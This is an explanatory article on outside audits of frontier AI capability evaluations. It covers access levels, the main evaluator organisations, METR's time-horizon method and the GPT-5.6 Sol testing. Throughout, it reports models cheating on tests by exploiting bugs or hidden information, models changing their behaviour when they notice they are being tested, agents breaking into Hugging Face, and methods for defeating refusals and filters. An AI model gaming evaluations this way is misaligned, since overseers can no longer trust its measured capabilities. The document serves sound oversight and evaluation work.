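# Outside Audits of AI Capability Evaluations and Their Extension to Developers' Risk Management

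## What it means to audit a capability evaluation

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, especially whether it could help someone cause serious harm, for example by breaking into computer networks or working with dangerous pathogens. Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that build models at or near the highest current level of capability. They run these tests on their own models and use the results to decide what protections a model needs. An audit of a capability evaluation is an independent check of whether the test measured what the developer claims and whether the result supports the decision that followed. People also use "audit" for several related activities that require different skills and access and support different conclusions.

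### From a test result to a decision

A developer cannot determine a model's abilities from its design. Training on large amounts of internet data can teach a model things that nobody intended. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of knowledge of how to perform illegal activities. So the developer finds out what the model has learned only after training it.

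The next step depends on the developer's safety framework, its published policy on severe risks. The framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company has said it will apply stronger safeguards or stop. Suppose one threshold is that a model could substantially help a person with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon. Nobody can test that directly, so staff give the model tasks that stand in for parts of the work, such as finding the mistake in a failed laboratory protocol, and compare its answers with those of human experts. If the model does badly, the company treats the threshold as distant and keeps its ordinary protections. If the model does well, the framework requires stronger protections: training the model to refuse harmful requests, filters that block dangerous exchanges, and tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers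 that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy). According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers' own teams typically assess the capabilities first and the safeguards afterwards. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes the process as a cycle of testing, fixes and more testing before the company decides on release. The company faces a similar decision about internal use, since a model can do damage inside the company or be stolen before any customer uses it.

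All of this depends on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, extra training and computing time that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. Weak elicitation lets a dangerous capability go undetected, which Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) call a false negative in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. The opposite error, a false positive, overstates the model's ability and may cause a delay or unnecessary safeguards, but a false negative can put a dangerous model into use under protections meant for a harmless one.

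False negatives are also harder to rule out, because a model that fails a task a hundred times may still be able to do it, whereas one success proves that it can. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the worst behaviour that an evaluation finds as a lower bound on how bad things could get. Evaluators told NPR about a newer worry, that models increasingly notice when they are being tested and change their behaviour to pass.

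Brundage and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that a developer will manage all this alone, though in principle it could. Its staff may not foresee every way outsiders could be harmed, and the company that judges the risk also wants to ship on time. Publishing everything would not solve the problem either. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), some of the relevant information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. This is the case for an outside evaluator, an organisation independent of the developer that sees more than the public does and reports its assessment.

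### Four activities under one name

In the talk *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Miranda Bogen complained that people use "red teaming" (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses), "auditing", "evaluation" and "impact assessment" sometimes as synonyms and sometimes for very different things. She feared checkbox exercises that produce false confidence. For frontier models, at least four activities need separate names.

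An outside evaluator can run its own test on the model, setting the tasks, choosing the tools and reporting what the model did. It can do this without knowing how the developer tested the same ability. If the two results agree, that does not show that the developer's method was sound, because both teams could have made the same mistake.

Auditing a capability evaluation literally means checking the developer's test. The evaluator wants to know which version of the model the staff tested, how many attempts it had, whether refusals lowered the score, and whether the scoring marked good answers wrong. Charnock and colleagues point out that outsiders can interpret and validate a reported result more accurately when they know, for instance, whether the company tested a fine-tuned variant, meaning a version with additional training for the purpose. Sometimes the evaluator reruns part of the test,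 but sometimes it only reads the records and has to trust that they are complete.

Developers now write risk reports, which use test results and much other evidence to argue how much risk their models or practices pose. A review of such a report examines whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) published one in May 2026 (METR, 2026). Anthropic had argued that the catastrophic risk from its model Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable one, automating research and development was very low. METR did not think that Anthropic's report adequately supported this conclusion, though the conclusion could still be true.

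An audit of the organisation assesses the whole company against stated criteria. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets the applicable standards. The criteria may come from the company's own framework, from law or from industry practice, and the auditor may assess whether the company follows them (a compliance review) or whether they suffice to control the risk (an adequacy review). How much an audit reveals depends heavily on the criteria. If a company claims only to have thought about safety before releasing a product, an auditor can confirm the claim, but people learn little from the confirmation. Brundage and colleagues say that outside reviewers rarely confirmed specific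 claims up to the end of 2025, partly because companies had made few claims specific enough to confirm.

### Producing facts and analysing evidence

In a forum post on third-party risk assessment, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI systems, divides projects in another way, into those that generate facts and those that analyse existing evidence. The fact-generating projects include dangerous-capability tests by METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and security penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break into a company's systems. He classes METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk as evidence analysis. A few projects do both.

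He doubts that one organisation should both run particular tests and assess the whole case. The skills seem very different to him. He also expects outsiders to generate only a small part of the relevant facts in the period of greatest danger, with the company reporting the rest, so whoever weighs the whole case would be several steps removed from whoever runs a particular test. He sees little use in putting the people who attack a company's network in the same office as those who write the overall assessment, and he finds it odd that widely read papers, including *Frontier AI Auditing*, treat the two jobs as one.

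His point about penetration testers is convincing, but it applies less well to capability tests. A reviewer who has to judge whether a low score reflects low ability needs to know the many ways such tests fail, and running them is probably the best way to learn. Anthropic lists an understanding of how evaluations go wrong among the things it wants from an evaluator. Checking a developer's test can also involve both measurement and analysis, since rerunning the test produces new facts and reading its records does not. The distinction is still useful to readers of a published result, because a new measurement can be wrong if the test was poor, while even a well-reasoned analysis can be wrong if the company supplied false or incomplete facts.

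In both kinds of work, the reader may not see all the evidence behind the conclusion. In Shlegeris's classification, capability tests tend to withhold the evaluator's own private material, while METR's sabotage review drew on the company's secrets. He calls this "evidence-laundering", though he says he doesn't mean the term as a criticism. To identify it, he asks whether the conclusion depended on facts that the report does not state.

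### What the evaluator gets to see

Casper and colleagues describe auditors' access using three terms from software testing and a fourth of their own. Each kind of access lets auditors investigate questions that the others do not.

Black-box access lets the evaluator send inputs to the model and study the outputs. The evaluator can then test whether the model completes a given task, which no written description of the model can settle. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an audit needs at least black-box access because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system under examination.

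Gray-box access lets an evaluator see some of the model's internal information, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. The evaluator can use these probabilities to work out how likely the model was to give an answer that it did not print. Suppose the model gives a certain dangerous answer once in a thousand attempts. An evaluator who samples a hundred outputs has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it (0.999 to the power of 100). An evaluator with the probabilities can multiply those for each successive word of the answer and get the one-in-a-thousand figure directly. This works for a short answer known in advance, but much less well for a long task with many routes to success.

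White-box access is full access to a system, including its weights, its activations (the internal signals that arise as it processes an input), and the ability to train it further. It lets an evaluator test whether a model that refuses a task can still do it. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. If a little training brings an ability back, the model had learned to refuse the task without losing the ability to do it.

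The paper also describes a way to gather evidence that a behaviour is absent, which sampling alone can hardly provide. Suppose an evaluator is worried that a model panders to its users' politics. The evaluator trains a simple classifier to tell from the model's activations whether the user has revealed conservative or liberal views. If the classifier fails, the model probably does not represent the difference and so cannot act on it. The paper acknowledges that such methods are still imperfect, and the classifier may have failed only because it was weak.

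Outside-the-box access covers information about how the company built, tested and deployed the system, including training data, source code, documentation and internal test results. With the training data, an evaluator can check whether the model was trained on the test questions, which is hard to determine from the weights. Brundage and colleagues stress that each of the first three kinds of access includes the one before, while outside-the-box access is separate, so an evaluator can have every document without access to the model, or the reverse.

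Researchers define these labels differently. Brundage and colleagues count access to a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before its answer, as gray-box, while Charnock and colleagues say black-box access may occasionally include it. Casper and colleagues count custom fine-tuning as white-box access, but Brundage and colleagues count it as outside-the-box. An evaluator's statement that it had "gray-box access" is therefore hard to interpret without a list of what it received. Charnock and colleagues treat the time allowed for the work as a separate matter, which makes sense because an evaluator may learn less from three days of deep access than from a month of shallow access.

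The four activities need different mixtures of access. Black-box access is enough for an independent test of some value. A review of a risk report depends mainly on documents, and an audit of the organisation depends on material unrelated to the model's internals, such as the board minutes, approval emails and staff interviews that Brundage and colleagues list.

### Why METR's early work was not an audit

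METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, and reported in March 2023 on tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Some people took this for an audit, but METR has since said that nobody should consider it to have audited either model and that it never meant to claim to provide meaningful oversight. It described the work as informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or as research collaborations. Confidentiality agreements covered all of the work. METR had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and there was no formal expectation that its findings would affect release decisions.

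METR's access was also inadequate. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, which describes the model and its risks, acknowledged that the testers could not fine-tune the model and never had the version that went on sale, which was better at solving problems and could handle longer inputs. The card said the testers would have to work on that final version and do their own fine-tuning before anyone could reach a reliable judgement. METR's 2023 work was an independent test under restrictive terms. It had no criteria to hold the company to and was not entitled to reach a public conclusion.

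METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* now lists 15 reports on models, the latest from September 2026. It also lists reviews of developers' risk assessments and a risk assessment that covered companies rather than one model at its release, which METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that in October 2026 six METR employees had office space at Anthropic and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams.

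Whether any of this counts as an audit yet is a matter of degree. Brundage and colleagues say that auditing in their full sense did not exist at the end of 2025. Yet they count METR's sabotage review among the first audits at the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence a conclusion deserves. The evidence now available comes from evaluators' own tests of models, reviews of developers' tests and risk reports, assessments of whole companies and of incidents, and, most recently, evaluators who work inside the developers. A few dozen organisations worldwide produce this evidence, according to one estimate given to NPR, and their skills differ widely.

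## The organisations and their skills

At least three outside organisations tested GPT-5.6 Sol before OpenAI released it in the summer of 2026. METR's *Updates* lists a June evaluation of the model. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers the model's knowledge of virology and molecular biology, and Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of the company's assessments, records tests for deception and sabotage. These three organisations could not easily have done each other's work, because outside evaluators tend to specialise in one kind of risk or one way of examining a model, and most of them are small.

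### The skills

Evaluators do much of their work before anyone runs the model. They begin with threat modelling, which means working out how a harm could happen and which steps a model could make easier. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues) describes turning the threat model into specific questions that a test can plausibly answer.

Someone then has to write tasks that resemble the real work, have outcomes the evaluator can score, and cannot be done well without the ability being tested. That last requirement is hard to meet with current models. METR found that an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheated on difficult evaluations by accessing hidden information, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Task writers also need domain expertise, since a software engineer cannot judge whether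 advice on growing a virus would work.

Elicitation requires mostly software engineering and patience. Apollo Research told applicants in a job advertisement that they would run evaluation campaigns every couple of weeks on models from the major developers, and would learn how different models behave in a way that almost nobody else does. It was also hiring engineers to build the internal software that makes this pace possible.

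After a test, evaluators read the transcripts, the full records of what the model wrote and did. A score of zero can mean that the model lacked the ability, refused the task, ran into a broken tool, or suspected a test and held back, and the transcript often shows which of these happened. A long test can produce far more text than a small team can read, so evaluators increasingly use other AI models to search it. Someone still has to check that the searching model did not miss an important passage.

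Evaluators need statistical skills because tests are small and a model's behaviour varies between runs. If a model solves 6 of 20 tasks, its true success rate on tasks of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 54 per cent (the 95 per cent confidence interval), so an evaluator could not confidently rank it above a model that solved 3. The choice of formula also affects the results, and METR has published research notes on how much its own modelling assumptions change its findings.

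Evaluators also have to keep secrets. They may have access to unreleased models, a developer's confidential documents, and test questions that would help someone build a weapon, which makes even a small nonprofit worth attacking. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from that year. In March, attackers stole an API key that gave access to publicly available models at METR's expense. METR later found attackers systematically probing its internet-facing systems. It believes that attackers reached no sensitive information in either case.

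The table lists the main organisations that do this work, with the kind of product each typically delivers.

| Organisation | Legal form | Main skill | Typical product |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | Autonomy and risk assessment | Pre-release evaluation; review of a risk report |
| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation | Scheming and deception | Assessment for a developer's system card |
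| Redwood Research | Nonprofit | Loss-of-control risk | Analysis of a safety argument or an incident |
| SecureBio | Nonprofit | Biology | Benchmark; pre-release testing report |
| Irregular | Company | Cyber | Tests of models in simulated attacks |
| Transluce | Nonprofit | Model behaviour and evaluation methods | Study of how well tests work |
| Goodfire | Company | Model internals | Analysis of a model during training |
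| FAR.AI | Nonprofit | Safeguard testing | Attempts to get past refusals and filters |
| Gray Swan, Haize Labs | Companies | Safeguard testing | Large-scale or automated attacks on a model |
| Faculty | Part of Accenture | Safeguards and model values | Evaluation inside the developer |
| Vals AI | Company | Professional tasks | Benchmark for an industry |
| UK AISI | Government institute | Many risks | Model tests; research; free software |
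| US CAISI | Government institute | National security risks | Model tests; contracts for new evaluations |

### Autonomy, scheming and loss of control

Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, founded METR in 2022. METR studies AI agents, which are models that use a computer to carry out many steps on their own. It says it aims to find out whether developers are on track to lose control of these agents. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

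METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve that relates the human time to the model's chance of success. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. This puts models from different years on one scale, but the evaluator must keep writing longer tasks as models improve and pay people to do them. METR staff also attack developers' own defences. In 2026 one staff member spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and a METR employee later did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research.

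METR is funded mainly by donations. Its donors include foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute. It also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI models for the European Commission. It takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers, but the companies do let it run their models for free, giving it what it calls "significant free tokens".

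METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised roughly $71 million in commitments within six months. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) compares this with METR's total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, but the two figures measure different things, since donors may pay a commitment over several years. For example, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced in October that about $17 million of a $38 million award shared with the research institute RAND would support work at METR. That is more than all the contributions METR reported for the year, so at least part of the award must have counted towards other years. METR clearly has much more money than before, but these figures do not give a reliable growth rate.

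Its staff has grown more slowly. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* counted 20 employees in early 2024, and CNBC found fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026. According to Business Standard, Barnes has said that METR struggles to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised. METR has recruited from leading PhD programmes and turned some of its contractors into employees. Skilled people now seem to be scarcer than money at METR, though Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, may be right about the field as a whole when he told CNBC that the problem "as always, is money". Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that hiring is also awkward because anyone with the necessary expertise has probably crossed paths with the companies during their career.

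Apollo Research studies scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. It puts a model in situations where deception or sabotage would help it reach some goal, and records what the model does. Apollo's list of published assessments has 16 entries from August 2024 to July 2026. Twelve concern OpenAI models, three concern Anthropic's and one concerns Meta's. Apollo Research's *About Apollo* says that the company ran evaluations for all major labs in 2025, but its list for that year names only OpenAI and Anthropic. Unpublished work may explain the difference. One of the Anthropic entries records that Apollo took on Claude Opus 4.6 but declined to give any formal assessment of it.

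Apollo has changed more than any other evaluator in the table. Apollo Research started in 2023 with eight researchers and engineers, under the legal umbrella of the nonprofit Rethink Priorities. In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) argued that a nonprofit could not meet the growing demand for its work. The company also raised money from venture investors to build a separate product business. To protect its purpose, it reserved two board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, holds the first seat, and the second will exist only when the board has grown to six.

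The product, Watcher, monitors AI agents that write software and blocks harmful actions. Apollo said that it would first seek customers among companies at the forefront of building or using agents, so it could end up selling to a developer whose models it also assesses. Its research priorities have also changed. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) ranks evaluations second, behind research into how scheming arises, because nobody can predict from tests of today's models what the next generation will do. That reasoning is scientifically sound, but for developers and regulators who want somebody to test each new model, it means that one of the few experienced teams has put other work first.

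Redwood Research studies safeguards against similar dangers. Much of its research is on how a developer could stay safe even if a model were actively working against it, for instance by having a weaker but trusted model check the stronger one's actions. This makes its staff useful critics of a developer's safety argument. Redwood also joined METR in investigating the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

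### Biology and cyber

SecureBio's best-known product is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 expert-checked questions about troubleshooting in virus research, which people usually learn in the laboratory and seldom find in textbooks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, supported the test through its work with the AI Safety Fund, a grant programme, according to the Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. The fund also gave Apollo a grant for tools that detect scheming, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. So evaluators that are separate from the developers may still receive money through a body that the developers set up.

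SecureBio reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited its benchmarks in their model cards or risk frameworks. Few outside tests have become a common measure across developers. SecureBio says that how benchmark scores translate into real-world danger is an open question, which it addresses partly by testing more than recall. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk by a member of its AI team, covers agents that carry out biological tasks with specialist software, and AI-written protocols that researchers then tried in a laboratory.

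SecureBio also works for governments. It won a contract from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In February 2026 it announced that it would spend three years developing biological evaluations for the European Commission, in a consortium led by FAR.AI (SecureBio, 2026). OpenAI gave SecureBio two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol to test, the likely release version and one without the usual training to refuse, which SecureBio calls "railfree". An evaluator can use the railfree version to measure the model's knowledge of dangerous biology without first having to get around its refusals.

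Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks. According to CTech, an Israeli business publication, its scenarios range from getting past antivirus software to attacks the model runs by itself. The company dates from 2023 and raised $80 million in two rounds weeks apart. Sequoia, an American venture firm, invested in both. Irregular (2025) says it works with OpenAI and Anthropic and already earns millions of dollars a year.

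Irregular stands out because it also works on defence. According to its *Introducing Frontier AI Security*, it wrote a paper with RAND on how developers can prevent the theft of model weights, and it helps the UK government assess the cyber abilities of frontier models. Someone who knows what an AI attacker can do can better judge whether a company's defences would stop one. Irregular's funding is on the same scale as METR's recent commitments, but it comes from investors who expect a return, and the company's customers include the developers whose models it tests.

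### Behaviour, internals and safeguards

Some organisations specialise in a method that applies to many risks. Transluce, a nonprofit, builds tools for understanding how models behave, including Docent, which uses language models to search large sets of transcripts for patterns. Transluce is also set to audit a developer's evaluations. Under an agreement that OpenAI announced in November 2026, it is to look for gaps and possible improvements in OpenAI's own tests of whether its models behave as intended, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

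Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it processes an input. Its researchers use interpretability to find out what a model is learning during training, while the developer can still change how it is trained. ITPro reports that Goodfire's work at OpenAI is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish its findings. Goodfire is therefore as much an adviser to OpenAI as a check on it. Few other evaluators could do this work, because it requires white-box access (access to the model's internals) and people who know how to use it.

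Safeguard testers check whether the protections around a capable model hold. They try to talk the model out of its refusals, disguise a harmful request so that a filter misses it, or split the request into innocent-looking parts. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, does this alongside broader safety research, and also organises other evaluators as leader of the European consortium. Gray Swan runs public competitions in which large numbers of people try to break models, and Haize Labs writes software that searches for successful attacks automatically. Competitions turn up attacks that nobody on a small team would have thought of, while automation lets a tester repeat thousands of variants each time the developer changes the model. A failed attack is by itself only weak evidence that the safeguards hold, just as a model's failure on a capability test is only weak evidence that it lacks the capability.

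### Commercial firms and public institutes

Vals AI, a for-profit startup, measures how well models perform industry-specific tasks. CNBC reports that it grew from eight employees to about 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. It tests models' usefulness to businesses rather than severe risk, but both kinds of testing require much the same skill in writing realistic tasks and scoring them reliably. The company's growth shows that customers will pay for that skill.

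Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, entered frontier evaluation through a contract with Anthropic, which pays it directly to test safeguards and assess whether models behave in line with human values. Faculty can draw on the staff of one of the world's largest consultancies, while the nonprofits have a few dozen people each. A large firm can train people and run several teams at once, but having more staff does not guarantee the specialist judgement that METR finds hard to hire.

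The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) works on a wider range of topics than any of the private evaluators. Its publications cover human influence, cyber and autonomous systems, alignment, control, societal resilience and the science of evaluations. It also provides Inspect, a free software package for building and running evaluations, so smaller organisations do not have to write their own. CAISI, its American counterpart, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, within the Commerce Department. Both institutes test models and pay outside organisations. UK AISI is one of METR's funders, and CAISI commissioned work from SecureBio. A government institute can give cleared staff access to classified information about weapons, which most private evaluators cannot see.

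### Bodies that set standards or rate policies

Several organisations that often appear alongside the evaluators do a different job. The AI Evaluator Forum, for example, is an industry group that publishes AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions under which an outside evaluation should take place. Evaluators publicly answer its questions about access, time and conflicts of interest. SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to test the model GPT-6 Astra, and that it received four. AEF-1 says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. NPR found SecureBio's figures in the disclosure, so the standard helped make the short testing time public, although it did not get SecureBio more time.

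The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage founded, works on what audits should cover and how to grade them. It does not test models for developers. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates the safety frameworks that companies publish. Its raters work from public documents, so they can tell when a policy lacks a threshold or a named decision-maker, but not whether staff follow the policy.

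These roles overlap. SaferAI belongs to the consortium that develops evaluations for the European Commission, and Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, is head of governance at Transluce. Because the field is so small, the people who write the standards often have to meet them too. They know what is practical, but they may set weaker standards for themselves than the public would want.

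### Which evaluations suit public bodies

Thurnherr and colleagues wrote a memo on who should develop a given evaluation. Its lead authors include Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford. They focus on designing a test rather than running it or judging the result, though they accept that the boundary is blurry, since anyone who interprets a result may need to know in detail how the test was built.

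They compare four arrangements for developing an evaluation. A government institute can develop it alone, which offers independence and security but costs a lot and does nothing to build up other evaluators. It can bring in contracted experts, who add specialist knowledge but are difficult to coordinate. It can give grants to third parties, who have more freedom to experiment but are harder to supervise; AI companies can also fund such work. Finally, the AI developer can do the work cheaply and with great expertise, but it has a conflict of interest.

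To choose among these, the paper considers the risk and the method separately. The questions about the risk are how rare the necessary expertise is, whether the work involves classified information, how urgent the evaluation is, and how important it is that its designers have the right incentives. The questions about the method are how much access to the model it requires, what it costs, what technical skills it takes, and how easily an outsider could verify that it works. The answers first narrow the field to those able to develop the evaluation. From that group, the paper favours whoever can produce an effective test fastest while being independent enough for the risk at stake.

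In their examples, the answer changes within a single subject. An evaluation of whether a model could give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons may need classified information and deep access, so they assign it to government institutes. An evaluation of whether a model helps people use unclassified knowledge for the same purpose needs biologists more than classified information, so they would fund several third parties and perhaps also require developers to produce evaluations that others can verify. They reach the same answer for cyber misuse when the tester needs only black-box access. SecureBio's European contract closely resembles the arrangement they recommend for unclassified biology.

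The criteria can conflict. A developer usually has the best access to its own model and may be the quickest to build a test, but it also has the strongest reason to build a lenient one. The memo's response is to consider whether a public body would notice if the evaluation did not work, and how long that would take. This condition is sensible, but public bodies need enough skilled people to do the checking, and they recruit from the same small pool as everyone else. The memo gives no weights for settling such conflicts, and states that it is not intended as a complete procedure for making every decision.

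They also warn against leaving everything to government, because an institute could become a single point of failure if it lost its budget. They would prefer public bodies to help create a market, with free tools, grants, accreditation and clear guidance on which evaluations matter most. Several of them worked at organisations that such a market would benefit, including Apollo Research and SecureBio. Private evaluators depend on staying on good terms with the companies they test to get access to models, and money alone would not fix this. Their most useful proposal is for a government institute to negotiate access on the evaluators' behalf, which would reduce that dependence.

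## Independent tests of the models

An outside evaluator needs the developer's permission to test a model before its release, and usually has to accept the developer's terms. The evaluator then chooses how to run and score the test, and some of these choices can change the result several-fold.

### From the contract to the report

*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from OpenAI's agreements with evaluators. Under these terms, an evaluator's findings about a model that is not yet on sale are OpenAI's confidential information, and the evaluator needs written approval to publish them. Some of the agreements let researchers publish noncommercial results from the public version without approval. OpenAI offers to pay all its evaluators, in money or in free use of its models, though some decline. It says that payment never depends on the result.

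The version of a model that an evaluator receives can affect the results. Developers save many versions, known as checkpoints, during training, and an early one may be weaker than the one customers will use. OpenAI said in a survey response published by the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors of its 2025 model o3 had received early checkpoints and final launch candidates. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint, a railfree version and the model's full chain of thought.

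The evaluator then has to choose a harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, keeps track of what it has done and lets it retry after a mistake. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better in the company's own simulated cyberattacks when the harness condensed the earlier parts of a long session so that the model kept the context it needed. An evaluator that wants to find the most a model can do should tailor the harness to that model. To compare several models fairly, it should normally use the same harness or set of harnesses for all of them, although this may understate what some of them can do.

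The model attempts each task several times within a fixed budget of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Software can score a task with a checkable outcome, such as a program that has to pass hidden tests, but other tasks need an expert to score them. SecureBio compared GPT-5.6 Sol's answers to biology questions with those of PhD-level experts, gave the model longer tasks such as designing proteins and programming a laboratory robot, and had its own scientists question the railfree version by hand.

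Reading the transcripts of a model's test runs can substantially change its score. According to OpenAI, METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from shortcuts that avoided the real work, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours when these were excluded.

Finally, the evaluator writes its report and the developer comments on it. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and says the review did not change its conclusions or their tone. It acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. OpenAI then published its own summary in the model's system card,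 with a link to the full report, but left out METR's numerical estimates and suggested that the model's cheating might come from training it to follow instructions and persist at a task. Where an evaluator has published its own report, it is a better source than the developer's summary.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR calculates a model's time horizon from software tasks that take a skilled person anywhere from a few minutes to a day or more. The curve that it fits to the model's successes and failures is logistic, meaning S-shaped, and relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time:

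P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Fitting the model finds the values of h and β that best match the recorded successes and failures. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of task length adds the same difficulty, so going from one minute to two adds as much as going from four hours to eight.

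Suppose a model has a horizon of 8 hours and β is 0.6. The curve then predicts that it will succeed on about 65 per cent of 4-hour tasks, 35 per cent of 16-hour tasks, and 80 per cent of tasks that take about 1.6 hours. A person who needs dependable work from the model would therefore care about a horizon much shorter than 8 hours. These times are how long the tasks take a human, and the model may finish much faster.

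To estimate a model's time horizon well, METR needs both tasks that the model usually solves and tasks that it usually fails. If the model solves nearly everything, METR has little data on how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. This problem was modest in late 2025, when METR put the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes, within a range of 75 to 350, but it is much worse for recent models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer.

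UK AISI applies the same idea to cyber tasks and has run into the same difficulty. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports an 80 per cent time horizon, using human timings for just over a third of the tasks and expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time. UK AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which keeps the figures comparable across models but makes them poor estimates of any one model's full ability. It accepts that the limit is too low to show what the newest models can do, but without it their success rates are so high that UK AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

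### Three time horizons for one model

GPT-5.6 Sol added a problem that longer tasks alone would not solve. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than it had for any other public model on the same harness. By cheating it means exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task rules out, to get a better score. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
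|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None stated |

METR usually counts cheating as failure. This makes sense for someone who needs the work done, since a model that finds the answer key has not done it. But it may underestimate ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting these attempts as successes may overestimate ability. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the fit. The upper end of the resulting interval was 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

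METR also had to decide which attempts counted as cheating, and it thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can influence how often a model cheats. UK AISI's results support this, as a model can apparently have the highest cheating rate on one set of tasks and an ordinary rate on another. According to the OpenAI system card, UK AISI found that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12 per cent of samples in its cyber tests, slightly less than the 15 per cent for GPT-5.5.

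Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the usual method would have placed GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in capabilities. METR's own test contributed little to this conclusion, which may well be right. The argument from the trend also assumes that capabilities have not jumped suddenly, which is one of the things people want an outside test to check.

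### UK AISI's cyber ranges

Time horizons are estimated from many separate tasks, whereas a real cyberattack requires a long chain of dependent steps. UK AISI tests models on such chains using cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to attack. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a corporate network in 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. UK AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it.

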